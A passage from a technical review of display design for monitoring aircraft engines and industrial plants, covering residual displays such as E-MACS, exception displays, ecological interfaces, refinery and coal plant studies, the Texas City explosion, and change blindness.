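These faults need very different responses. If the flow meter is faulty, the operator can order a repair and carry on. A leak may be dangerous, depending on the liquid. If the gauge is stuck, the tank will reach its alarm limit in three hours, and an alarm that uses the same gauge won't sound.

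A second comparison, between the valve position and the outflow reading, can narrow the choice. A clean outlet passes 10 m³ an hour with its valve 50% open and 8 with it 40% open. If the valve is at 50%, the outflow meter is probably faulty. If it is at 40%, the meter's reading matches the valve position, so the operator should suspect one of the other three faults. The gauge's noise is another clue, because a working gauge fluctuates by about half a point while a stuck one gives exactly the same value every minute.

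This reasoning assumes the outlet is clean. A fouled outlet might really pass only 8 m³ an hour with its valve at 50%, and the operator would then blame a working meter. Each extra comparison adds another assumption that could be wrong.

### E-MACS, an engine display built on residuals

With conventional aircraft engine dials, pilots must supply the expected values from memory. In *Task-Oriented Display Design*, Abbott (1989) divided controlling and monitoring a jet's engines into 35 small tasks. Five of them required pilots to compare a reading with their own estimate of what it should be. Abbott, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, designed the Engine Monitoring and Control System display, or E-MACS, to calculate those estimates for them.

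Its model consists of third-order polynomials. With a single input x, such an equation has the form:

expected value = a + bx + cx² + dx³

E-MACS has three inputs: the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, its altitude and its engine pressure ratio (EPR). EPR is the pressure at the back of the engine divided by the pressure at the front, and pilots use it to set thrust on this type of engine. The model uses these inputs to calculate the expected exhaust temperature, fuel flow and speeds of the two compressors (N1 and N2). Abbott found the coefficients by regression on data from a simulated engine. The model uses different equations depending on whether the valves that release air from the compressor are open or closed. Oil pressure, temperature and quantity hardly depend on power, so their expected values are constants.

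An engine can take 5 to 10 seconds to reach high power after the pilot advances the throttle from idle. If the model calculated expected N1 from the throttle position, every large throttle movement would produce a false residual. EPR changes along with the engine, which should keep the actual and expected values close together.

Each variable has a column that extends up from a horizontal line when the reading is above its expected value and down when it is below. On a healthy engine the columns are very short. Abbott chose this format partly because earlier experiments had found that adding variables to the display did not increase the time people took to spot an abnormal value.

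The column's height depends on the residual as a percentage of the variable's full scale. The column is green up to 10%, yellow from 10% to 15%, and red beyond that. The three zones are equally tall, so the range from 10% to 15% takes up as much space as the first 10%. This makes serious deviations look larger but compresses the small early ones.

A residual alone can hide a dangerous value. When a healthy engine runs at very high power, its N1 may exceed the caution limit of 94% while matching its expected value exactly. Oil quantity can also fall below its lower limit while the residual stays small. The expected value is 1.2 gallons, the limit is 1.0, and the gauge covers 0 to 5, so at 0.9 gallons the residual is only 6% of full scale, which would be green. Abbott therefore merged the limits into the columns. For example, the N1 column starts to grow at 89% and reaches the yellow zone at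 94%, even if the residual is zero. The drawback is that a tall column can now mean either that the engine is behaving unexpectedly or that it is healthy but running at high power. A number above each column gives the actual reading, which helps the pilot tell which is the case.

On Flight 855, the E-MACS rule would have turned some of the oil columns yellow before the crew knew that all three engines were leaking. At 0915, the gauges for engines 1 and 3 were 3 quarts below their usual reading, a residual of −14% of full scale. But the gauges' error could be just as large, so the columns for healthy engines could have turned yellow too. If the tolerance is narrower than the instrument's error, the display will give false warnings however good the model is.

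### Finding faults before a limit

*A Simulation Evaluation of the Engine Monitoring and Control System Display* (Abbott, 1990) compared E-MACS with an electronic engine display based on the one in the Boeing 757 and 767. In a flight simulator, 16 pilots each made two takeoffs and two in-flight power increases with each display. One of the takeoffs and one of the power increases included a fault, for a total of 32 faults per display.

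Pilots normally give the engine display only brief glances, so Abbott blanked it most of the time. During takeoff it was visible for four seconds after the pilot advanced the throttles, and later twice for two seconds each. In flight it was visible for three seconds. The pilots had no other task, and neither display had a separate alerting system.

They detected all 32 faults with E-MACS and 18 (57%, according to Abbott) with the conventional display. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), they rated E-MACS 1.2 for ease of monitoring and the conventional display 3.9.

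The test used four faults:

- EPR readings that were too high on both engines
- rising oil temperature on the left engine
- excessive N2 speed on both engines
- exhaust about 80 °C too hot on both engines

With the conventional display, pilots missed the false EPR all eight times it appeared. They found 18 of the other 24 faults, or 75%, so the false EPR accounts for more than half of the difference in detection between the displays.

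Abbott based the EPR fault on the crash of an Air Florida Boeing 737 in Washington in 1982. When something blocks the pressure probe at the front of the engine, EPR reads too high. A pilot who sets the usual takeoff value then gets less thrust than intended. On the conventional display, the EPR looks right and the other readings are within their limits. Comparing the two engines doesn't reveal the problem either, because both have the same fault.

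In E-MACS, the false EPR reading goes into the equations for N1, N2, exhaust temperature and fuel flow. It makes their expected values too high, so the correct readings appear too low. The pilot can see that something is wrong, but the columns show deviations only for four working sensors, because EPR has no column. This did no harm in the experiment, because pilots only had to report a problem and stop the run. A pilot who had to find the cause might have looked in the wrong place.

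Without an alerting system, the conventional display looks somewhat worse than it would in service. Four of the 14 missed faults had passed a limit, so an alert might have caught them. The other ten, including all eight false EPRs, stayed within limits, and ordinary alerts would not have detected them.

Other features of the test favoured E-MACS. The pilots had memorised the engine's limits, but most had little experience of its normal readings, so they could not easily estimate expected values themselves. The model's equations came from the simulated engine it monitored, and a real engine would not match them so closely. Abbott gives no count of false alarms in the runs without faults. The experiment is good evidence that pilots can read residuals in a few seconds when they are looking at them, but it did not test whether pilots would look at them when busy.

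### Messages and green bands

Hornsby (1992), in *Engine Monitoring Display Study*, tested expected values on pilots who were also flying. At Boeing, ten pilots qualified on the 757 flew a simulator by hand and followed air traffic control instructions while faults developed. When they noticed a fault, they pressed a switch, then named the variable, the engine and whether the reading was high or low.

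Hornsby kept the dials of the standard 757 display and added a green band beside the scale to mark the range of values predicted by an engine model for the current conditions. When a reading left that range, a text message appeared, such as "MONITOR L ENG N1". The new display also gave ordinary alert messages when a reading passed a fixed limit, which the standard display did not do for these engine variables.

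| Display | When the reading changed colour | When a message appeared | Average detection time | Faults identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | At the limit | Never | 18.6 s | 92% |
| Standard with alert messages | At the limit | At the limit | 13.5 s | 98% |
| Green bands | On leaving the expected range | Never | 12.2 s | 92% |
| Monitor and alert messages | On leaving the expected range | On leaving the range, and again at the limit | 7.8 s | 82% |
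| Green bands with both kinds of message | On leaving the expected range | On leaving the range, and again at the limit | 6.7 s | 80% |

The detection times differed significantly overall, but comparing the top and bottom of the table is unfair. Hornsby timed detection from the start of the fault, and the displays with an engine model changed colour sooner because a drifting reading leaves its expected range before it reaches a limit. Pilots who reacted equally fast to every colour change would still have had shorter times with the model. The earlier signal is an advantage of calculating expected values, but it is not evidence about the best way to draw them.

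Some pairs of displays give a fairer comparison because their colours changed at the same point. Adding alert messages to the standard display cut the time by 5 seconds, and adding both kinds of message to the green bands cut it by 5.5 seconds. Adding green bands to a display that already had the messages cut it by only 1 second. Hornsby notes that the differences within these pairs were not statistically significant, so they are suggestive at best.

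No two displays differed only in the bands. Pilots were 6.4 seconds faster with the display that had bands and no messages than with the standard display, but its colours also changed earlier. They were only slightly faster with it than with the display that had ordinary alert messages, even though those messages came later. A message near the pilot's main instruments seems to have made up for most of the delay. If pilots had been following the needles closely, they would have noticed many faults before any colour change, and the display would have made less difference to their times.

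The lower accuracy with monitor messages may be partly due to the design of the experiment, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. The ordinary alerts generally named the engine, the variable and the direction of the fault, while some monitor messages left out the direction. Pilots often pressed the switch and read out the message before they noticed that part of the answer was missing. The simulator removed the fault five seconds after they pressed the switch, so the dial might no longer show which way the reading had gone. In an aircraft the fault would still be there, but a complete message would save the pilot from having to check the dial.

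The pilots rated the usefulness of the alert messages at 4.6 out of 5, the monitor messages at 4.2 and the bands at 2.7. The bands' small size may have lowered their rating. Pilots also tended to describe a fault by how the reading was moving, as in "right EGT increasing", rather than by where it was relative to the band. The pilots were all captains, whereas the first officer usually monitors the engines, and several found it hard to keep the engine display in view while flying by hand. Hornsby suggests that a first officer with more time to watch the engines might have produced different results.

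### Hiding readings until they deviate

Software that can compare every reading with its expected value may not need to show normal readings. Douglas Aircraft and General Electric developed an engine display based on this principle, known as display by exception, in 1979. *Evaluation of Advanced Displays for Engine Monitoring and Control* (Summers, 1993) compared a later version with E-MACS and with the standard instruments of the MD-11, a three-engine airliner.

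In normal flight, Summers's exception display showed thrust and fuel flow but left most of the other engine gauges blank. When one of an engine's variables differed from its expected value by more than 10%, the gauges for that engine appeared. They looked like the standard instruments, with a green tick at each expected value, and the bar for the deviating variable turned amber. During an engine start, all the gauges for that engine were visible.

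Twelve pilots flew a simulator with each display in turn and met eight faults on each, 96 per display. Unlike in Abbott's experiment, every display also had the aircraft's usual alerts. Pilots missed 10 faults with the standard instruments and none with either of the other displays. All ten misses were faults that set off no alert:

- two "hung starts", in which an engine stops speeding up before it reaches idle
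- three cases in which one engine's N1 levelled off too low for takeoff
- five slow losses of oil

The oil loss resembled the one on Flight 855. The engine normally held about 16 quarts and lost one a minute. No alert came before the end of the run. With a tolerance of 10%, the model could flag the leak after a loss of 1.6 quarts, or about a minute and a half.

Pilots detected five of the eight faults sooner with both model-based displays than with the standard instruments: the hung start, low N1, high exhaust temperature, loss of oil and high oil temperature. They detected low oil pressure significantly faster only with the exception display. Detection times did not differ significantly between the displays for an overheating engine start or a compressor stall. In the stall, N1 fell by 18 points a second, which is hard to overlook on any display.

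Earlier detection made the most practical difference when the exhaust temperature rose during takeoff. With the standard instruments, four pilots abandoned the takeoff at about 130 knots, and the others either didn't notice the fault before lifting off or waited until they were airborne to respond. With either of the other two displays, pilots noticed the fault and abandoned the takeoff well below the highest speed at which they could safely do so.

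Identifying the fault was harder. Summers counted 5 recognition errors with the standard instruments, 10 with E-MACS and 6 with the exception display, and the difference was not significant. But all five errors with the standard instruments were cases where pilots had not noticed the fault. Pilots shut down the wrong engine three times with E-MACS and once with the exception display.

The layout probably explains some of these errors. Abbott had placed the same variable for each engine side by side, as on conventional instruments. Summers's version of E-MACS grouped the columns by engine instead, and eight of the 12 pilots said this caused confusion. Colour also misled two pilots. During a hung start, the exhaust temperature column turned red because the temperature was too low, and they took the fault for an overheating start. Summers recommended going back to Abbott's grouping and using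 red only for real limits, with amber for other deviations.

Seven pilots found the exception display easiest to use overall, four chose the standard instruments and one chose E-MACS. Some who liked the exception display said it gave them less to monitor, but four pilots disliked being left out of the monitoring. Three objected that they could not see a trend until it had reached 10%. During the experiment the pilots could not call up the hidden gauges, although the design would normally allow it. A pilot without gauges also has no independent way to check whether the software is working.

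Summers used the same engine model to run the simulator and to calculate the expected values. Without a fault, the residuals were therefore almost exactly zero, and the displays had little chance to produce false warnings. Six pilots said the validity of the engine model would be an issue in certifying the exception display. Because the results come from a nearly perfect model, they are probably the upper limit of what pilots would get from a real one.

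### Drawing a residual or announcing it

Together, the experiments support calculating expected values more strongly than they support any particular way of displaying them. The model helped most with faults that had not reached a limit, such as the false EPR and the slow oil loss. Ordinary alerts cannot detect these faults, and a pilot can find them on conventional dials only by knowing what the readings should be.

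Pilots who are busy flying need something to draw their attention to the residual. Messages apparently did this in Hornsby's experiment, while the green bands added little. But Summers's pilots were also flying, and they missed nothing with E-MACS, which had no special messages for deviations from the model. The E-MACS columns both grew and changed colour, which made them more conspicuous than Hornsby's narrow bands.

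Every display that used a model in these experiments changed colour or revealed hidden gauges when a residual passed a threshold, which in effect alerted the pilot. None of the experiments tested a residual drawn without such a signal, so they cannot show whether pilots would notice a small residual growing. Pilots need to notice this to monitor proactively. Summers recommended enlarging the normal part of the E-MACS scale so that pilots could see deviations before they reached 10%.

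Announcements have drawbacks that these simulators largely avoided. With a less accurate model, a threshold tight enough to catch faults early would also produce false messages. Drawing the residual can show small deviations without interrupting anyone. A reasonable design would draw the residual all the time and announce it only when it is large or persistent, but the experiments did not compare thresholds.

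A message also has to describe the disagreement without naming a cause. For the tank, "LEVEL 8 POINTS BELOW FLOW BALANCE" gives the variable, the size and direction of the deviation, and what the level was compared with. "TANK LEAK" would be quicker to read but wrong if the gauge had stuck, and an operator who believed it might look for a leak while the tank filled and came close to overflowing. The operator needs to see the gauge, both flow meters and the valve opening together to work out which fault has occurred.

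## Showing related variables together

A value can look normal until it is compared with the values it depends on. In the fouling tank, the level stays at 60% and the outflow at 10 m³ an hour until the outlet has lost half its capacity. Over that time, the flow per percent of valve opening falls from 0.2 to 0.1 m³ an hour. To notice this, an operator has to compare the outflow with the valve opening. Designers have tried to make such comparisons easier with ratios, aligned bars, polygons, heat maps and drawings of the physical laws that link the variables. Results from several experiments with professional operators support these displays, but often only in some situations, and the displays compared usually differed in several ways at once.

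### Why separate limits miss a fault

If the inflow varies between 8 and 12 m³ an hour and the outlet valve opens between 40% and 60% to match it, any combination of values within those two ranges counts as normal when each variable is checked separately. That includes an inflow of 8 m³ an hour with the valve 58% open. A clean outlet would need the valve only 40% open at that inflow, so this outlet has lost 31% of its capacity.

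On a plot of valve opening against inflow, the normal ranges of the two variables form a rectangle, but the normal readings lie in a narrow band along its diagonal. If the valve normally stays within 2 percentage points of the opening required for the inflow, the band covers 19% of the rectangle. The other 81% consists of abnormal combinations that pass both range checks.

A computer can measure how unusual a combination is with the Mahalanobis distance. For two variables, the formula is:

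distance² = (z₁² − 2rz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the readings' deviations from their means, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the variables, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. If r is 0.95 and the inflow and valve opening are both 1.5 standard deviations above their means, the distance is 1.5. If the inflow is instead 1.5 standard deviations below its mean, the distance is 9.5. A trend graph of this distance would show the fouling, but the operator would still need the separate readings to work out what had changed.

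### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up. They pumped liquid into the 170-foot tower for about three hours while almost none flowed out.

The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, so it could not show how far the liquid had risen. It was also miscalibrated, and its reading fell as the tower filled.

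| Time | Gauge reading | Level according to the gauge | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator at the control board believed the gauge because in earlier start-ups the level had dropped as the tower heated up and liquid filled the surrounding equipment. He did not know that the night shift had already filled that equipment. A second high-level alarm had failed, and its silence seemed to confirm that the level had fallen. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. A trend graph of the level would have shown the gentle fall he expected.

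The flow readings contradicted the level reading. At 10:10, the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was wrong, because the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even so, the two readings implied a gain of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour. With that gain, the level could not keep falling for three hours.

The inflow and outflow were on different screens, and the system did not calculate the balance between them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this made it harder for the operator to recognise that he needed to send liquid to storage.

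A better display might not have been enough. The operator was knowingly keeping the outlet valve shut because he thought those were his instructions. He was also responsible for two other units, and investigators found fatigue, poor training and a poor handover between shifts. But when the tower's pressure rose at about 12:41, he became concerned about the lack of outflow and began to open the valve. Liquid did not start to leave until 12:59, and the tower overflowed 15 minutes later. His concern suggests that he could have reached the right conclusion earlier if something had drawn his attention to the flows.

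Investigators had found a similar problem after explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. The control system showed the plant only in detailed sections. It did not calculate the balance between what flowed in and what flowed out, and the operators did not know how to calculate it themselves. Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommended that control systems include an overview of the whole process and, where appropriate, summaries of these flows.

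### Ratios, balances and aligned bars

For the fouling tank, the simplest combined value is a ratio:

flow per percent of opening = outflow ÷ valve opening

The ratio of production rate to valve opening starts at 0.2 and falls to 0.1 as the outlet loses half its capacity. When production rises from 10 to 12 m³ an hour, the valve opens from 50% to 60% and the ratio stays at 0.2, so the operator can use the same normal value at any production rate. If the outlet fouls steadily, the ratio falls in a straight line, like the outlet capacity in the forecasting example.

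Ratios become unreliable when the denominator is small. If the flow meter is off by 0.1 m³ an hour, the ratio is off by only 0.002 when the valve is 50% open but by 0.05 when it is 2% open, which is a quarter of the ratio's normal value. The ratio alone also doesn't show which reading changed. It halves whether the valve opens twice as far to pass the same flow or the flow drops by half while the valve stays still, so the display has to show both readings next to the ratio.

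A balance subtracts outflow from inflow instead of dividing one by the other, and can also give an expected tank level. At Texas City, even two bars showing inflow and outflow on the same scale would have shown that the inflow was nearly five times the outflow.

Bars can also compare variables with different units if the designer scales them so that all their normal values have the same height. For the tank, the bars for inflow, outflow and valve opening would normally line up at the top. If production rises by 20%, all three bars grow by 20% and their tops stay level. If the outlet loses half its capacity, the valve's bar becomes twice as tall as the others.

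The straight line across the tops is an emergent feature, a visual pattern that appears only when the designer combines several variables. Other examples are the symmetry of a shape and parallel lines. An operator can notice a break in such a pattern without reading each value. A row of short columns on E-MACS indicates a healthy engine in the same way.

However, the pattern has to match a real relationship. If the designer added the tank's level to the row of bars, the line would break whenever production changed, because the level should stay at 60% while the other three variables move. Operators would soon learn to ignore the broken line.

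### Polygons and heat maps

A polygon display, also called a radar plot, gives each variable an axis that extends from a common centre and joins the values with lines. The hexagon on the anaesthesia machine worked this way. A polygon with four axes, for the tank's level, inflow, outflow and valve opening, could show normal running as a square standing on one corner. If the outlet lost half its capacity, the valve's corner would move out to twice its normal distance. But a healthy change in production would also distort the square, unless the designer scaled each axis to an expected value that changes with production.

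Polygons can also have emergent features that mean nothing. For example, the area depends on the order of the axes:

area = ½ × sin(360° ÷ n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁)

Here n is the number of axes and each r is a value's distance from the centre. Suppose three of six variables have the value 1 and the other three have the value 2. If equal values are next to one another, the products add up to 14, but if they alternate, the sum is 12. Both polygons show the same six values, but the first is 17% larger and looks lopsided, while the second is an equilateral triangle. The three smaller values lie on the triangle's straight sides, so they don't form visible corners.

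A test at a coal-fired power station exposed another weakness, reported in *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009) by EPRI, a research organisation for the US power industry. New screens used polygons to compare the station's eight pulverisers, the mills that grind coal for the boiler. Each corner stood for one mill, so equal readings produced a regular octagon. But operators shut mills down when the station needs to generate less power, and a stopped mill's corner moves to the centre. If every second mill stops, the octagon becomes four spikes with no area. One operator complained that the polygons turned into a mess at part load, and the designers revised that part of the screen.

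A polygon also shows only the present moment. Drawing a series of polygons, one for each hour, can add history and make a developing distortion visible. *Improving Proactive Decision Making with Object Trend Displays* (Eftychiou and Dowell, 2016) is about combining such shapes, known as object displays, with trends.

A heat map is a grid of coloured cells whose colours show each variable's deviation from normal. Each row is a variable and each column is a time interval, so an operator can see which variable changed first. A heat map can show many variables in a small space, but it is harder to read a value from a shade of colour than from the height of a bar. The map also has to cover enough time for the problem to become visible. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, tested a heat map that showed the last six minutes, which would be too short to show fouling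 that takes three weeks.

### Ecological displays

Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente proposed in 1989, is a method for deciding which relationships to display. Designers usually know how to help operators handle the faults they can foresee. Rasmussen and Vicente also wanted to help operators handle unforeseen faults, by showing the constraints that the plant must obey whatever has gone wrong. The designer first describes the plant at five levels.

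| Level | What it describes | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the plant exists | Supply liquid steadily without overflowing |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass and energy | The level rises when more flows in than out |
| Generalised function | General functions that produce those flows | Filling, storing and draining |
| Physical function | The equipment and what it can do | An outlet that passes 20 m³ an hour with its valve wide open |
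| Physical form | Location and appearance | Where the tank, pipes and valve are |

A conventional plant diagram mostly covers the bottom two levels, and an ecological display adds the upper ones. For example, the designer could draw the tank's inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and its outflow as a bar below, with a line joining their right-hand ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and slants more as the inflow exceeds the outflow by more, so the operator can see how fast the level should be rising. At Texas City, the display would have shown the operator a strongly slanted line while the level reading fell.

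A second line could join the outflow to the valve opening. If 0 to 100% on the opening scale spans the same width as 0 to 20 m³ an hour on the flow scale, this line is vertical when the outlet is clean and tilts as the outlet fouls.

Turning the analysis into graphics is harder than these two lines suggest. *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring* (Upton, Doherty and O'Regan, 2007) calls the method's principles for visual design quite abstract and sometimes difficult to apply. For example, the three design teams whose displays Vargas compared started from the same analysis of the same plant but produced screens that looked nothing alike.

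Vargas also describes a 2002 experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which people diagnosed faults in a simulated pasteuriser significantly better with an ecological display than with a conventional one. Some participants found parts of the ecological display difficult at first but later preferred them.

### Ecological displays in a nuclear control room

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the method on licensed nuclear operators. Six crews from a boiling-water-reactor plant, each made up of a reactor operator and a turbine operator, used a full simulator of their plant at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the turbine operators.

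The experiment compared three kinds of display:

- a computer version of the plant's original wall panels
- an improved version with small trend graphs and some combined graphics
- the ecological displays, with information on mass and energy such as heat lost and heat gained

Each crew went through six scenarios. With each display, they faced one fault that plant procedures could resolve and one that the procedures could not. Each scenario ran for 5 to 10 minutes before any alarm, and the crew then had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the fault. An expert watched and awarded points for actions that specialists had listed in advance.

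Averaged over all scenarios, the three displays did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). The ecological displays had a clear advantage only before the first alarm, and only for the faults without a procedure. This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) after the researchers adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators found each period, and it accounted for 12% of the variation.

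Operators do their proactive monitoring in this period, so the result is important if it holds up. But it rests on six runs with the ecological displays and twelve with the other two, and the expert presumably knew which display each crew was using. The theory had predicted an advantage for unforeseen faults both before and after the alarm, and that broader effect was not significant (p = 0.19). Lau and colleagues suggest that the advantage disappeared after the alarm because operators then spent more of their time carrying out actions, for which all three displays had the same controls. That may be right, but the alarms were also identical and could have removed the advantage by showing every crew where to look.

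The crews received about seven hours of training. A plant would have to provide similar training for every operator, and the experiment did not test whether less would be enough.

### Overview displays in refineries

Refinery operators often keep an overview of the whole process on one screen and open others for detail. *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays* (Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues, 2010) compared two such overviews in a study of 18 professional operators from two refineries. The schematic overview showed numbers on a plant diagram. The functional one showed the same variables as gauges with their normal ranges and alarm limits, grouped by their role in the process.

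The operators watched recordings of a simulated plant while matching pictures of flags, a task that stood in for the other work operators do while monitoring. They called out each time a variable moved between its normal, abnormal and alarm ranges. Each recording paused twice for them to answer questions about the plant's condition.

Operators detected 28.8% of the changes with the functional display and 11.9% with the schematic one. They also answered more questions correctly with the functional display (62.8% versus 56.4%). Both differences were statistically significant. The operators matched about as many flags with either display. The gain in detection was smaller in complex scenarios, possibly because too many gauges were changing at once.

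The functional display differed from the schematic in both its gauges and its layout, so the experiment could not separate their effects. The operators credited the gauges. If they were right, most of the benefit came from showing each variable beside its limits, which operators using the schematic had to remember, rather than from grouping related variables. Honeywell, which makes control systems, leads the consortium that paid for the study.

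Vargas tested three further designs from members of the same consortium on 48 operators at a Sasol plant in South Africa. They had an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each used one of these displays for two nine-minute scenarios:

- Calm Water, a horizontal line with a peak or valley wherever a variable deviated
- Heat Map, a coloured history for each variable
- Visual Thesaurus, a set of gauges with different shapes for level, temperature, flow and pressure

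Calm Water has the clearest emergent feature, because its line is flat only when every variable is normal. The operators had to click a button for each variable that changed state while also looking after a second simulated system.

| Measure | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes correctly reported | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Average response time | 27 s | 29 s | 38 s |
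| Score for monitoring the second system | 58 | 44 | 52 |
| Questions about the plant answered correctly, first scenario | 23% | 41% | 37% |
| Questions about the plant answered correctly, second scenario | 44% | 39% | 46% |

Operators reported significantly more changes with Calm Water than with either of the other displays, and responded significantly more slowly with Visual Thesaurus. When they monitored the second system, only the difference between Calm Water and Heat Map was significant.

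Calm Water's advantage may come from its buttons rather than its flat line. It was the only display that bolded the button for a deviating variable, so operators could find the right button without looking at the line. Vargas considers this explanation unlikely, because operators who watched only the buttons should have known less about the plant, and overall the displays did not differ significantly in how well operators answered the questions. But in the first scenario, operators using Calm Water answered only 23% of the questions correctly, far fewer than the others, as would be expected if they were watching the buttons. Eye-tracking data could have settled the question but were unusable. A conventional plant diagram was also on screen throughout, and nobody knows how much the operators relied on it.

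The Heat Map was also at a disadvantage because the operators had to report when a variable crossed from abnormal to alarm values, and its shades changed gradually, with no visible boundary between the two. None of the scenarios required the operators to use the history shown on the Heat Map.

The scenarios contained 24 to 47 changes in nine minutes, or 160 to 313 an hour. Vargas cites a study that found about three abnormal situations an hour in a normal week and 53 an hour during an upset. The low detection rates are therefore poor estimates of how much operators miss at work. Vargas expected operators to detect 60 to 80% of changes if they occurred at a realistic pace, but did not test this.

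Both refinery experiments counted a change only when a variable left or entered one of its own ranges. They are evidence about how quickly operators can scan many variables, but not about whether operators can spot an abnormal combination of individually normal values, as in the fouling tank.

### The coal plant comparison

The test that showed the weakness of polygons did include faults of this kind. It was run in 2009 on the training simulator of Gerald Gentleman Station in Nebraska. Eight operators went through four scenarios twice, once with the station's graphics from the early 1990s and once with new ones. Half of them used the old graphics first. The new graphics had an overview of the whole unit, normal ranges beside the readings, and trend graphs that were always visible.

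In the third scenario, a damper that controlled air to the boiler jammed while operators were reducing the station's output. The damper's position no longer matched the controller's command, though the position was not alarming in itself. Six of the eight operators noticed the problem with the new graphics and three with the old. The order in which they used the graphics makes the result harder to interpret.

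| Attempt | Noticed with old graphics | Noticed with new graphics |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Second, after meeting the same fault | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The first attempts are the fairer comparison, because the operators didn't know what was coming. If the graphics made no difference and four of the eight operators were going to notice the fault anyway, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that all four were in the group with the new graphics. That would be fairly strong evidence if this had been the only fault in the test.

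The other faults did not follow the same pattern. In the same scenario, operators noticed a jammed damper on one of the mills sooner with the old graphics. In the last scenario, a pump failed and operators had to cut output by half while two important valves stuck. Two operators missed the first valve with the new graphics, and EPRI lists no misses with the old. Two missed the second valve with the new graphics and one with the old. One operator lost the whole unit with each set. Completion time did not depend on the graphics in any of the four scenarios.

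EPRI nevertheless reports that operators detected malfunctions earlier and more easily with the new graphics. PAS, which wrote the report, had also published the handbook that the new designs were based on. But the operators had used the old screens for years and had only a 90-minute introduction to the new ones, so the comparison may underestimate what they could do with practice. They especially praised the overview and the trend graphs, and said that the old screens spread the information they needed over too many pages.

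EPRI also quotes a larger study at the chemical company Nova, in which 21 operators dealt with simulated faults. They detected faults before an alarm 48% of the time with new graphics and 10% with traditional ones. With the new graphics, they handled 96% of the faults successfully instead of 70%, and took 10.6 minutes instead of 18.1. Nova's new design also showed the operator more views at once and added trend graphs to them, so the figures measure the combined effect of all these changes.

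The new screens at Gerald Gentleman showed both the controller's command and the actual position of valves and dampers, but several operators said the difference between the two was not clear enough, which explains why operators missed some of the valve and damper faults. One operator had found both jammed dampers by reading the numbers instead of looking at the graphics. The designers then redrew the indicator to make a mismatch stand out, but the operators did not repeat the scenarios with it.

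## Highlighting, annotations and anomaly marks

Some operators in the coal plant test missed the jammed damper even though the new graphics showed its position. To draw attention to a reading like this, a designer can highlight it, annotate it or attach an anomaly mark. Highlighting changes how an item looks when its state changes. An annotation adds text or an event marker to the data. An anomaly mark shows that a program called a detector has found an unusual reading.

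| Technique | What triggers it | What the operator sees | When it clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | The tank's level passes 80% | The number turns yellow | When the level falls again, or when the operator acknowledges it |
| Annotation | A person or program records an event | "Outlet cleaned" beside a line on the trend graph | When it scrolls off the graph or someone deletes it |
| Anomaly mark | The detector's score passes a threshold | A triangle beside the valve opening | When the score falls again, or when the operator dismisses it |

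Limit highlights and anomaly marks should look different. If both are the same yellow, the operator can't tell whether a reading has passed its limit or a program has flagged it as unusual. The operator can check a highlight by comparing the reading with its limit, but an anomaly mark is harder to check because its score may combine many readings.

The rule for clearing a highlight also matters. If the limit is 80% and the level hovers there, noise of half a point puts about every other reading over the limit, and the highlight flickers. A designer can prevent this by turning the highlight on at 80% and off at 78%. But a highlight that clears itself leaves no trace if a pump stops and restarts while the operator is on the telephone. A highlight that stays until the operator acknowledges it keeps the event visible, although the screen may be full of old highlights after a busy hour.

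### Change blindness

A change normally catches the eye because it produces a brief flicker or movement. If the observer is looking elsewhere at that moment, or something hides the flicker, the observer can find the change only by comparing the present scene with a memory of the earlier one. That memory usually contains little detail. In a typical laboratory test of change blindness, people see two versions of a picture separated by a short blank screen, and they take surprisingly long to find even a prominent difference.

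On a busy display, other movements can mask a change even if the screen never goes blank. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, distinguish two ways of missing it. An observer may never look at the item, or may look at it but not register the change because other tasks demand too much attention. Moving the item to the middle of the screen helps only with the failure to look.

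In St. John and Smallman's *Getting Back Up to Speed* (2006), people who watched a simulated naval airspace without any aid missed up to 48% of the significant changes that occurred during interruptions, and 30% of those that occurred while they were watching. People also tend to overestimate their ability to notice changes. In an earlier experiment by Smallman and St. John, participants' confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task.

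### Highlighting on a muted screen

A highlight stays on the screen after the flicker has gone, so an operator who missed the change can still notice it. But it has to stand out, and one yellow number is hard to find on a screen with green pumps, blue tanks and orange pipes. Many control room designers therefore recommend muted screens, with equipment and normal readings in grey and bright colours kept for abnormal states. Trendicons and RevealFlow both follow this principle. Colour should not be the only signal, though, because about one man in 12 has difficulty distinguishing some colours. A change of shape or a short label can convey the same information.

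Where the highlight appears also affects whether operators notice it. Vallières and colleagues use a model of attention in which the chance of noticing an event depends on how conspicuous it is, how far it is from where the person is looking, whether the person expects something there, and how much it matters. In tests of the model, people missed more alerts in places where alerts were rare, and this effect was largest for faint or distant alerts. A small yellow number in the corner of a screen that rarely shows alerts has all of these disadvantages.

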